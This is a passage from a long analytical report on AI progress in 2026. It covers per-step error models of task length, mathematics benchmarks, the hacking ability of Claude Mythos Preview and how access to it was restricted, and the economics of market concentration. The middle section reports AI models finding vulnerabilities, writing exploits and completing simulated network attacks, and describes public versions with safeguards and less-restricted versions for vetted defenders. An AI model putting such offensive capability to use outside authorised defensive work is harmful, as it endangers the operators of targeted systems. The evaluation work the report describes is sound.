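A time horizon can grow very fast while the model underneath improves slowly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same p^k that explains exact-match scores, where p is now the chance of getting one step of a task right and k the number of steps. Setting it equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for the number of steps gives

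H = ln s / ln p

| Chance that each step is right | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising accuracy per step from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to the score on a test of single steps, and raising it from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds less than a tenth of a point. Yet each improvement makes the tasks a model can complete about ten times longer. On a benchmark of short questions, progress would seem to have stopped. The last column shows how much shorter tasks must be when reliability matters. A model that finishes 693-step tasks half the time can reliably finish tasks of only about ten steps.

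When p is high, the length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. The time horizon can therefore double steadily without any sudden event, as long as the error rate halves steadily. Sinha and colleagues conclude that further investment may be worth its cost even when short tests show diminishing returns.

The formula leaves out how much compute it takes to halve the errors. If it took ten times the compute, a developer would pay ten times as much to double the length of task, which might or might not be worthwhile. The pace of recent progress suggests that something besides size also contributed. At fivefold growth a year, compute rises about 1.8 times in the 131 days that the horizon has taken to double. If size were the only cause, errors would have to fall faster than compute rises, which would be a far better return than ordinary scaling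 laws give.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout a task, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total.

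All but the smallest models got the first turn almost perfectly right, but accuracy per turn dropped as the task went on. The best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have stayed above 50% until turn 69.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns that the model could see. Even when the record had no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length itself did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they put more wrong totals into the record. The model was continuing the pattern it saw, including the mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning.

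Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct record of earlier totals almost perfectly, but they still became less accurate when the record contained errors. Qwen3 models with reasoning training kept their accuracy even when every earlier total was wrong.

The contrast was as sharp when models had to add many numbers in one turn. Without writing out their working, even DeepSeek-V3 and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 could add no more than six. DeepSeek-R1, which is V3 with reasoning training, could add more than 100, and Epoch AI estimates that it used only about 18% more training compute. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini corresponds to per-step accuracies of 99.99% and 99.8%.

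A model can also handle longer tasks by correcting its errors. If a model that errs on 1% of steps learns to catch and fix nine in ten of those errors, its effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and the tasks it can complete grow from 69 steps to 693, even though it makes errors as often as before. OpenAI reported that o1 learned to recognize and correct its mistakes, so a new skill of this kind could in principle produce a rapid change that nobody would have predicted by extrapolating p.

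Adding numbers is a very simple task, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing it well is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. METR's results point to another gap. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5 should succeed about half the time on every task near its horizon. METR found instead that it completes some of these tasks every time and others never. Much of the growth in time horizons must then come from models learning kinds of task they previously could not do at all, which the formula does not account for.

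### Mathematics as the test

The effect of reasoning training should be clearest in mathematics, where problems take many steps and one wrong step spoils the answer. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark contains its hardest problems, which are research-level. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

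That is fast even compared with the accelerated growth of the ECI. On ARC-AGI, one of the steeper benchmarks in the index, going from 5% to 97.6% would take a little over 30 ECI points, or more than two years at Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year. Models made that rise on FrontierMath in 14 months. Either its problems are unusually close in difficulty, so models became able to solve most of them at about the same time, or models improved faster in mathematics than in general. The two scores are also slightly less comparable because the problems were revised.

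AI then helped to solve problems that no person had solved. In November 2026 it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, so two companies had the ability on the same day. The problem is an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP question and had been open since the late 1970s.

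80,000 Hours recounts that in 2025 analysts had instead come to expect slower progress, once they worked out how much of the reasoning models' gain came from thinking time. Letting a model think for ten or a hundred times longer takes chips that do not exist yet, so they thought developers could not repeat the gain each year. Benchmark writers also misjudged the pace. Benaich observed in October 2026 that models were nearing the maximum scores within months on mathematics, science and coding tests that should have lasted for years.

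A forecast based on METR's trend would have come closer. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. If that doubled every 131 days, it would reach about 26 hours by September 2026, and if it doubled every 89 days, more than 50. But neither figure can be used to predict when a model will prove a given theorem, because METR measures a task by the time a person needs for it, and an open problem has no such time. A proof is also an exact-match test with a single question and no partial credit, so a forecaster has no earlier scores to extend. Rising FrontierMath scores indicated that research mathematics was coming within reach of the models, but not which problem they would solve.

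For the earlier models, AIME scores allow a rough comparison of how much size, training method and longer answers each contributed to the gains. GPT-4.5's much larger pretraining run raised the score from GPT-4o's 9.3% to 36.7%. The o1 model, which combined reasoning training with longer answers, scored 74.4% with a fraction of GPT-4.5's extra training compute, and voting among 64 answers added another nine points. On this evidence, the change in training method mattered most and also made the longer answers useful.

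The comparison may not hold in 2026. Reinforcement learning could not keep growing cheaply, and Epoch AI expected developers to go back to larger runs, so size may account for more of the later gains. OpenAI argued in 2025 that a better pretrained model would be a stronger base for reasoning. Separating the causes of these gains would require a series of models that differ in one respect at a time, and companies do not release those.

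Mathematics also suits this kind of training better than most work. A program can check a numerical answer, and proof checkers such as Lean can verify every step of an argument, so a developer can reward success millions of times without paying anyone to judge it. Much paid work can't be checked this way. When METR scored agents' work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, the agents did substantially worse.

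## Claude Mythos Preview: a sudden rise in hacking ability, and who was given it

Hacking, like mathematics, is work that a program can check, because an attack either gives control of the target or it doesn't. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so much better at hacking than its predecessors that the company decided not to sell it to the public. Its skill at hacking is the strongest recent candidate for a sudden new ability.

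Hacking combines finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that an attacker could use, with developing exploits, which turn those flaws into working attacks. An attacker needs both skills, but a defender can do a lot just by finding vulnerabilities, because programmers can fix a flaw that nobody has exploited yet.

### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, although automated tests had run the line of code containing it five million times. The model found nearly all of the vulnerabilities, and wrote many of the exploits, without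 human guidance.

Anthropic attributed these skills to general improvement, calling them "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* explains that a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find its flaws. Claw Times quotes a firmer statement from the company's technical post: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." That would make hacking the kind of ability Wei described, one that developers get without specifying it.

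Nobody outside Anthropic knows what it spent on the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's testing, describes the training only in general terms and gives no size, compute or cost. Outsiders have guessed that the model has ten trillion parameters or more.

### How large the jump was

Anthropic measured general ability with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This version applies the same method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores don't match the public ones. Anthropic's best models had been gaining 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead.

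Anthropic also tested the same index for acceleration by splitting its trend at an earlier model and comparing the slopes on either side. Progress sped up 1.86 times, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, with the split at Opus 4.5, and about 4.3 times, from 15.7 to 67.4, with the split at Opus 4.6. The larger ratio depends on two models announced two months apart, so the announcement dates affect it greatly. For example, a gain of 8 points in two months is 48 points a year, but the same gain in four months is only 24.

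Anthropic warned that the error bars were large, because few benchmarks are hard enough for a model at this level, and that it did not know whether the faster pace would continue. Nine days after the announcement, it released Claude Opus 4.7. That model scored only 1.0 point above the old trend, well within the usual variation, so the jump seen in Mythos Preview had not yet appeared in the models Anthropic sold to everyone.

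The jump also looks smaller when Mythos is compared with other companies' models rather than Anthropic's own earlier ones. *How good is Mythos?*, a sceptical essay from early May, estimated the model's score on the public index and put it one to two months ahead of the industry's trend, with a plausible range from one month behind to four and a half months ahead.

METR's time horizon estimate shows no clear jump either. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR tested an early version in March and estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Extending METR's trend since 2024 from Opus 4.5 gives about 15 hours by early April. The true figure could be well above 16 hours, but METR's tasks are too short to measure it reliably.

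The evidence for a jump is much stronger in hacking itself. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this capable would have arrived in about November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released soon afterwards, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

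Specialists following progress closely did not predict this rise. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

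### Whole attacks and partial progress

AISI also runs simulated attacks on small company networks. One simulation, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, involves industrial equipment. Between April and May, AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview and the stronger version that Anthropic's partners received in April.

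| Model | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | none |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 in the first report, 3 of 10 in the next | none |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

No model had completed either simulation before, but completing an attack is in effect an exact-match score, and ten attempts is a small sample. If Opus 4.6 and the early Mythos Preview had been equally good, and three of their twenty combined attempts had succeeded, all three successes would have come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten by chance.

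Counting steps makes the improvement look more gradual. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives an average of 22 steps for the early version and 16 for Opus 4.6. According to *How good is Mythos?*, the best attempt by Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28. Someone tracking the step counts could have predicted that a model would soon finish the simulation, though not in which month.

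The simulations are also easier than real targets because they have no staff or software defending the network, and models face no penalty for setting off alarms. So AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

Two newer benchmarks test exploits against real software, using flaws that developers have since fixed. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post on Anthropic's security blog by four of the company's researchers and a colleague, gives the results. On ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws, Mythos Preview exploited 157, about ten times as many as the 15 exploited by Opus 4.6, which was announced two months earlier.

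Strict scoring can also explain part of that rise. Suppose every exploit takes ten equally hard, independent steps. Raising the chance of getting each step right from 66% to 84% would then raise the success rate from 1.7% to 17.5%. The other benchmark, ExploitBench, gives credit for partial progress across 16 stages. Every model tested could trigger the flaws it was given, but only models since Opus 4.6 got any further, and only Mythos Preview regularly reached the later stages. It gained full control in 21 of 41 cases, and no other model did so under the same conditions.

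So a count of finished attacks would have missed some earlier progress. But an attacker needs a finished attack, and the number of those rose abruptly. Even a rise from 66% to 84% per step would be a large improvement for two months.

### Why the first tests missed the gap

In early June, Epoch AI put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend and well ahead of GPT-5.5. A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had pooled the security results then available and found Mythos Preview less than a month ahead of the trend, with GPT-5.5 just as good.

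They differ partly because they were judging different versions. Several early comparisons used the early Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI agrees was very close to GPT-5.5. AISI's results for the April version came out after the sceptical essay.

The tests were also too easy. On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treated this as the best evidence against a large jump, on the assumption that models could still score higher on the benchmark. But Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning that models are close to the highest possible score. About 5% of its descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and Epoch AI suspects that other problems lower the maximum further.

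Near the top of a benchmark, large differences in ability produce small differences in score. On the S-shaped curve behind Epoch AI's index, an improvement that raises one model's score from 50% to 72% raises another's from 95% to only 98%. If a few per cent of the questions are faulty, the second improvement is too small to distinguish from the errors.

AISI ran into the same difficulty. Only six of its shorter hacking tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even under a tight limit on how much text it could use. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt under the same limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted it. Both models did so well that the test could not show which was better.

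Cheng and colleagues say that no public benchmark for exploits was hard enough when Anthropic announced the model. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared within the following weeks, and they account for much of the lead Epoch AI found. Their results call for some caution because Anthropic ran its own models on both and some of its researchers contributed to ExploitGym, although ExploitBench's creators checked the Claude results. Epoch AI's estimate deserves more weight than the earlier one because it covers harder tests and the version people used.

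### Doubts about finding flaws

The evidence for a jump is much weaker for finding vulnerabilities than for exploiting them. The best-known doubter is Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and is one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the scan found one low-severity vulnerability and produced four false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing" (quoted by bubbles.town).

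Curl's developers had already searched the code with several AI tools, so the easier flaws were gone. That makes the scan a hard test, and it also suggests that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. But many flaws remained. Stenberg, in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl during 2026, as of November. Some of those came before the May scan and some may be in newer code, but the code Mythos Preview scanned probably contained more than the one flaw it found.

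In November an Anthropic scanning service sent curl's team 45 more reports. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and judged another 36 to be ordinary bugs. Stenberg praised the quality of the reports but thought the service labeled far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. He did not know which model it used.

Epoch AI found that 21 other organisations together recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's testing in under three weeks.

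However, these organisations were also searching much harder than before. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of the model for this purpose. An organisation that spends ten times as much on searching should find more flaws even with last year's model. A fair comparison would give an older model and Mythos Preview the same code and budget, but Epoch AI found no such test hard enough to be useful. The startup AISLE claims that some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic chose to publicise, though recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code is easier than finding it in a whole program.

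Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. That could matter a lot because people still have to check every report. The advantage probably comes from the model's skill with exploits, since writing a working attack proves that the flaw is real.

### A larger model, or practice at hacking?

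Anthropic says the model got better at hacking because it got better in general. Some outside researchers suspect instead that Anthropic trained it heavily on hacking with reinforcement learning. They have no inside information, but their argument is plausible.

Hacking is as well suited to reinforcement learning as mathematics is. An enormous amount of free software is available to practise on, and Anthropic already had the equipment for training models on programming tasks. It also had years of hacking tests from its safety work, which it could have turned into practice problems. When one skill improves much more than the rest, the usual cause is targeted practice, as happened with competition mathematics. On this view, a larger pretraining run made Mythos Preview somewhat better at everything, and its much greater improvement in hacking came from practice.

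Its scores only partly fit that description. *How good is Mythos?* found it roughly level with GPT-5.5 at using a computer's command line and slightly behind at searching the web, which suggests that its lead was concentrated in a few skills. But on Anthropic's own index, it was five months ahead of the company's trend in general ability, close to the seven months that Epoch AI found in hacking. The comparison is inconclusive because the two figures use different baselines, but it makes the jump in hacking look less isolated.

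The April version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones twice as often as the early version. A model normally keeps the same number of parameters throughout training, so this part of the jump probably came from further training rather than a difference in size. It is unknown whether that training included practice at hacking.

However, later models in Anthropic's Opus line did not quickly catch up with Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks, Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview at 29.2% and the later Opus 4.8 at 16.6%. If practice were all that mattered, Anthropic could have given Opus the same practice, though it may have chosen not to because it was selling Opus to the public.

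Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model to have these abilities. A developer could truthfully say this even after including some security problems among thousands of programming tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news summary, reads the statement too broadly, as meaning that the company used no security-related tasks in training. Anthropic also says that human research produced the advances behind the model, but it keeps the details secret.

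Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing what share of the reinforcement learning involved security. A better test would be to train two copies of the same pretrained model, one with security tasks and one without. Outsiders could train an existing, smaller model on hacking. If it matched Mythos Preview, that would show that this level of ability doesn't require a very large model, but not how Anthropic achieved it. Anthropic's explanation would look more likely if hacking and ordinary programming improved at the same time during training.

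The answer affects how easily rivals can follow. If the ability needs a very large model, only companies that can pay for one will have it, and those companies will probably get it whether or not they want it. If the ability comes mainly from practice, a rival needs only a decent existing model, suitable practice problems and some skilled engineers, which cost far less. Makers of open-weight models could then follow, and they would have learned from Anthropic's announcement that the effort was worth making. Those who favour the practice explanation expected open models to reach a similar level within about a year.

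### Who was given the model

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. After using up their free credits, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

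Anthropic held the model back so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. It noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, did not require this. Anthropic made that decision voluntarily and also chose who got access. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had urged Anthropic not to give the model to more organisations.

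This kind of concentration does not depend on the cost of training, because several companies may be able to build a model that very few people are allowed to use. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls the arrangement a differential access programme and describes its members as a few major technology companies. Smaller projects had more difficulty getting access. Stenberg signed a contract for access, waited for weeks, and then accepted an offer for someone else to run the scan.

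The restriction also covered much more than hacking. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best model for programming in general, but the partners' terms limited them to security work. Google and Microsoft, for example, could use it to check their software but not to write new products. Anthropic's own staff had been using it since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, which may have given the company an advantage in its research.

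On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two forms. It describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without the relevant safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. This let customers buy the company's best general model again, with only dangerous uses restricted. According to Epoch AI, Mythos 5 was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview.

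In October Anthropic expanded restricted access further. Security professionals beyond the original partners can now apply for one of three levels of access, each with fewer blocks than the public gets, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

*What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, a post on a widely read economics blog, argues that hacking ability could give the top AI developers market power. In security, each side needs a model at least as good as the other's. If attackers have the best model, defenders must buy it too, almost regardless of price. Even if attackers never get it, defenders still have to pay to search for security flaws. The top developers would then have a large, dependable income that competitors behind them could not easily take.

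That argument is stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. If older, cheaper models can find most of the flaws that matter, as the curl scan suggests, a defender can often manage without the best model. The price also depends on how many companies sell a model of that quality, and Anthropic soon had competitors.

### How soon OpenAI followed

Anthropic expected a longer lead when it announced the model, estimating that another company would take six to 18 months to release one with similar hacking skills. On the same day, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model.

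AISI published its first results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones twice in ten attempts, compared with three times for the early Mythos Preview, and did better on a range of shorter hacking tasks. Even counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, the lag was about nine weeks. OpenAI must already have been working towards similar abilities, because nine weeks is too short to copy the finished model.

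GPT-5.5 did not match the April version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners were using. That version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, twice GPT-5.5's best result, and was the only model to complete Cooling Tower. On Epoch AI's security index, its lead over the trend was about four months longer than GPT-5.5's, although the intervals around the two estimates overlap. OpenAI caught up with an early version within weeks but was probably several months behind the April version. That gap is still likely to be shorter than the six-month minimum Anthropic gave.

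The gap matters less to a buyer who can try more than once. *How good is Mythos?* put GPT-5.5's price per token at a fifth to a quarter of Mythos Preview's. If attempts use similar amounts of text, four with GPT-5.5 cost no more than one with Mythos Preview. If each GPT-5.5 attempt has a 30% chance of success, at least one of the four succeeds 76% of the time, compared with 60% for the single Mythos Preview attempt. A defender testing its own network can try repeatedly, but an attacker may get only one chance before someone notices. Extra attempts also don't help with a task like Cooling Tower if the cheaper model never succeeds at it.

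OpenAI also restricted the use of its model for hacking. It sold GPT-5.5 to the public with strict safeguards and gave less restricted versions to defenders it had vetted, including government agencies. By May, two companies had built models that could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, and both were deciding who could use that ability freely. On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues wrote that they expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to 12 months.

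## The economic argument that rising training costs favour a few firms

Anthropic decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview, but in the usual economic argument, AI capability becomes concentrated without any such decision, because the cost of training a frontier model rises until only a few firms can pay it. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), published in *Economic Policy* in 2025, sets out that argument in detail. Anton Korinek is the Virginia economist whose talk linked scaling laws to market structure, and Jai Vipra works on science and technology studies at Cornell University.

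### High fixed costs, low running costs

A developer pays to pretrain a model once, however many people use it. Adapting the model to a particular field, such as health care, is a smaller one-off cost for each field, and answering each question then costs very little. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $12 a year to run for each user. In its first year it costs $112 per user with 10 million users, but $22 with 100 million. To break even that year, a firm with 10 million users would have to charge about five times as much as a firm with 100 million, even if their models were equally good.

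Economists call this an economy of scale. Korinek and Vipra also point to economies of scope, because the same model can edit prose, check code and plan a holiday, which lets its developer spread the cost of training it over many industries.

According to Anthropic's share prospectus, most of the company's compute bill goes to training, research and its own use of Claude. These costs are fixed in that they don't depend on the number of customers, but the developer has to pay them again for every new generation of models.

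Forecasts of the cost of a single training run have tended to be too high. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in April 2024 that a frontier model cost about $100 million to train, that models in development would cost about $1 billion, and that costs were heading for $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost only about $400 million. But the final run is a small part of a developer's spending. OpenAI spent about $9 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, so staying at the frontier did cost roughly what Amodei projected, though per year rather than per model.

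An entrant also needs chips, data and skilled staff, which take time to acquire even with plenty of money. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for the data-centre processors that most developers train on. By 2024, 79% of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-collecting programs, while Google and Meta could train on material from their own platforms. Developers can get around a shortage of data by having models generate training text, but they then have to spend more on compute. Skilled staff prefer to work where there are plenty of chips and other good researchers, so a newcomer usually has to pay more to hire them away from the leaders.

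### From one leader to sixteen challengers

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) went through several versions, and the market it describes changed each time. In the first draft, from September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model. By the following spring there were two leaders, and the paper listed GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra at about 90% on the MMLU exam questions, with the next company at 81%. Korinek and Vipra expected a two-tier market, in which the few firms at the top might have some market power and everyone below competed hard.

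By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on the LMSYS leaderboard. That leaderboard borrows its scoring from chess. People compare two models' answers to the same request, and the difference D between the models' scores gives the chance that they prefer the higher-ranked one:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, so people would prefer OpenAI's answer about 55% of the time. Against Anthropic, the fourth-ranked company, the figure was 58%. Customers who see so little difference will tend to buy the cheaper product, and OpenAI had cut the cost of GPT-4's output by 92% in less than 20 months. Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, in which firms with equivalent products undercut each other until the price barely covers running costs.

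The count of 16 overstates how evenly matched the developers were. GPT-4 had finished training in 2022, so the others had caught up with a two-year-old model. OpenAI's own best model would by then have beaten the original GPT-4 in 71% of comparisons. Still, the top four were close together, which the spring version had not predicted.

Korinek and Vipra nevertheless kept their conclusion that the market tends strongly towards concentration. The two findings are compatible, because a price that only just covers running costs leaves nothing to pay for training. Firms can accept that for a while if they expect profits later, but not all of them can keep doing so as training costs rise. Some had already given up. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and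 Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing was an important factor in all three deals.

### How many firms fit in the market

How many developers a market can support depends on how fast training costs rise compared with sales. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear which will grow faster, and they give no formula. A standard textbook model of entry, which is not theirs, shows what is at stake. Suppose N identical firms sell the same product and each decides how much to sell. Each then earns S/(N+1)^2 before fixed costs, where S measures the size of the market. (A monopolist would earn S/4.) The earnings fall with the square because every additional firm takes some of the others' sales and also pushes down the price. If F is the fixed cost of developing a model, firms enter until

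S/(N+1)^2 = F

which gives N = √(S/F) − 1.

| Change | S/F | Firms | Price above running cost, as a share of a monopolist's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 9 | 20% |
| Fixed cost grows fourfold | 25 | 4 | 40% |
| Fixed cost and market both grow fourfold | 100 | 9 | 20% |
| Only the market grows fourfold | 400 | 19 | 10% |

The number of firms that can survive depends on how fast the market grows as well as on how fast training costs rise. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training grows 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, nine firms would fall to four after one year and one after two if the market did not grow at all. If the market tripled each year, seven would remain after two years. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown faster than its compute spending, which would favour competition if it were true of the whole market, but some of that revenue growth may have come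 at rivals' expense.

The model assumes that technology determines F, but AI developers choose how much to spend on training, taking each other's spending into account. John Sutton of the London School of Economics analysed such choices in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), a study of food and drink industries in six countries. Where firms can win customers by spending on quality or advertising, a bigger market makes it worth spending more. Spending then rises with sales, so the number of firms need not increase. In the table, a market that grows fourfold can support 19 firms. If the nine existing firms respond by quadrupling their training budgets, it can still support only nine.

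Language models look like a good example of Sutton's case. A developer can improve a model by spending more on compute, and the scaling law roughly predicts by how much. But spending escalates only if a slightly better model attracts many more customers. If most people are content with last year's quality, a company that doubles its budget gains little, and a cheaper competitor can survive.

### What made earlier markets tip

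Online platforms such as search engines and social networks also began with many competing firms that lost money for years. The losses eventually forced most of them out, and the survivors earned monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra attribute this concentration to economies of scale and scope, network effects, user data that improves the product, and users' reluctance to switch.

Network effects are much weaker for chatbots, because someone who uses ChatGPT gains almost nothing when a neighbour signs up. Users' reluctance to switch still applies. In late 2024 OpenAI had a large lead in users and income even though its rivals' models were nearly as good. Korinek and Vipra add a cause of concentration that platforms lacked, a feedback loop in which a developer uses its best model to build the next one.

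They also worry that cloud and chip companies will combine with model developers. When they wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing its own models, so it could have harmed a competitor by withholding computing power. OpenAI had asked its investors not to fund its rivals. Integration can also help customers, because a combined company adds one profit margin instead of two.

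Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, notes that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's first-quarter earnings, and that Alphabet, Google's parent, booked about $28.7 billion in similar gains. Sharma argues that such stakes give only an appearance of competition, because they tie developers to the companies they might otherwise displace. This concern is reasonable for Google, which sells a competitor to Claude and profits when Claude does well. But Anthropic could hardly have afforded to challenge OpenAI without money from large technology companies, so these investments also paid for some of the existing competition.

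### What a sudden ability would add

Prices stay low as long as customers can get much the same thing elsewhere. A sudden new ability would change that for any job only one company's model can do. Suppose a security test costs $10,000 when experts do it and $500 in computing when a model does it. Competition between two companies with such a model would push the price towards $500, but a company with the only such model could charge almost $10,000.

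With 2,000 tests a month, the only seller would earn up to $19 million a month above its running costs. At that rate, it would need a 21-month lead to recover an extra $400 million spent on training to get there first. A three-month lead would bring in $57 million. The return therefore depends on both the size of the jump in ability and the length of the lead, and a large jump that rivals match within a few months may be a poor investment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched the early Mythos Preview within weeks, at a much lower price.

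A short lead could be more valuable than this calculation suggests for two reasons. Customers who arrive for a new ability may be reluctant to switch after other developers offer it. Customers also compete with one another. *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* extends its argument about hacking to financial trading, lawsuits, fraud prevention and advertising, where last year's ability also loses its value once the other side has this year's. A developer that is repeatedly first, even by a few months, could then charge high prices most of the time.

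A few months earlier, the same blogger had wondered whether AI would resemble airlines or solar power, which are important industries with thin profits. The economist Jason Furman had also described competition at the frontier as fierce. The blogger's view changed mainly because of the success of programming agents, which seemed to leave two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, well ahead of the rest. But Second Thoughts expected those two to keep overtaking each other. If so, neither would keep customers to itself for long, though both could stay well ahead of everyone else.

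### Diminishing returns and the firms behind

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach et al., 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same scaling laws. If each increase in compute improves a model less than the last, extra spending gives the leader a shrinking advantage, and models trained on modest budgets ("meek" models) should come to perform almost as well as the best.

A scaling law with invented constants illustrates the effect. Suppose the loss is 1.7 + 1/C^0.1, where C is compute, and the leader always uses 100 times as much compute as the follower.

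| Follower's compute | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 2.33 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 2.20 | 2.02 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.95 | 1.86 | 0.09 |

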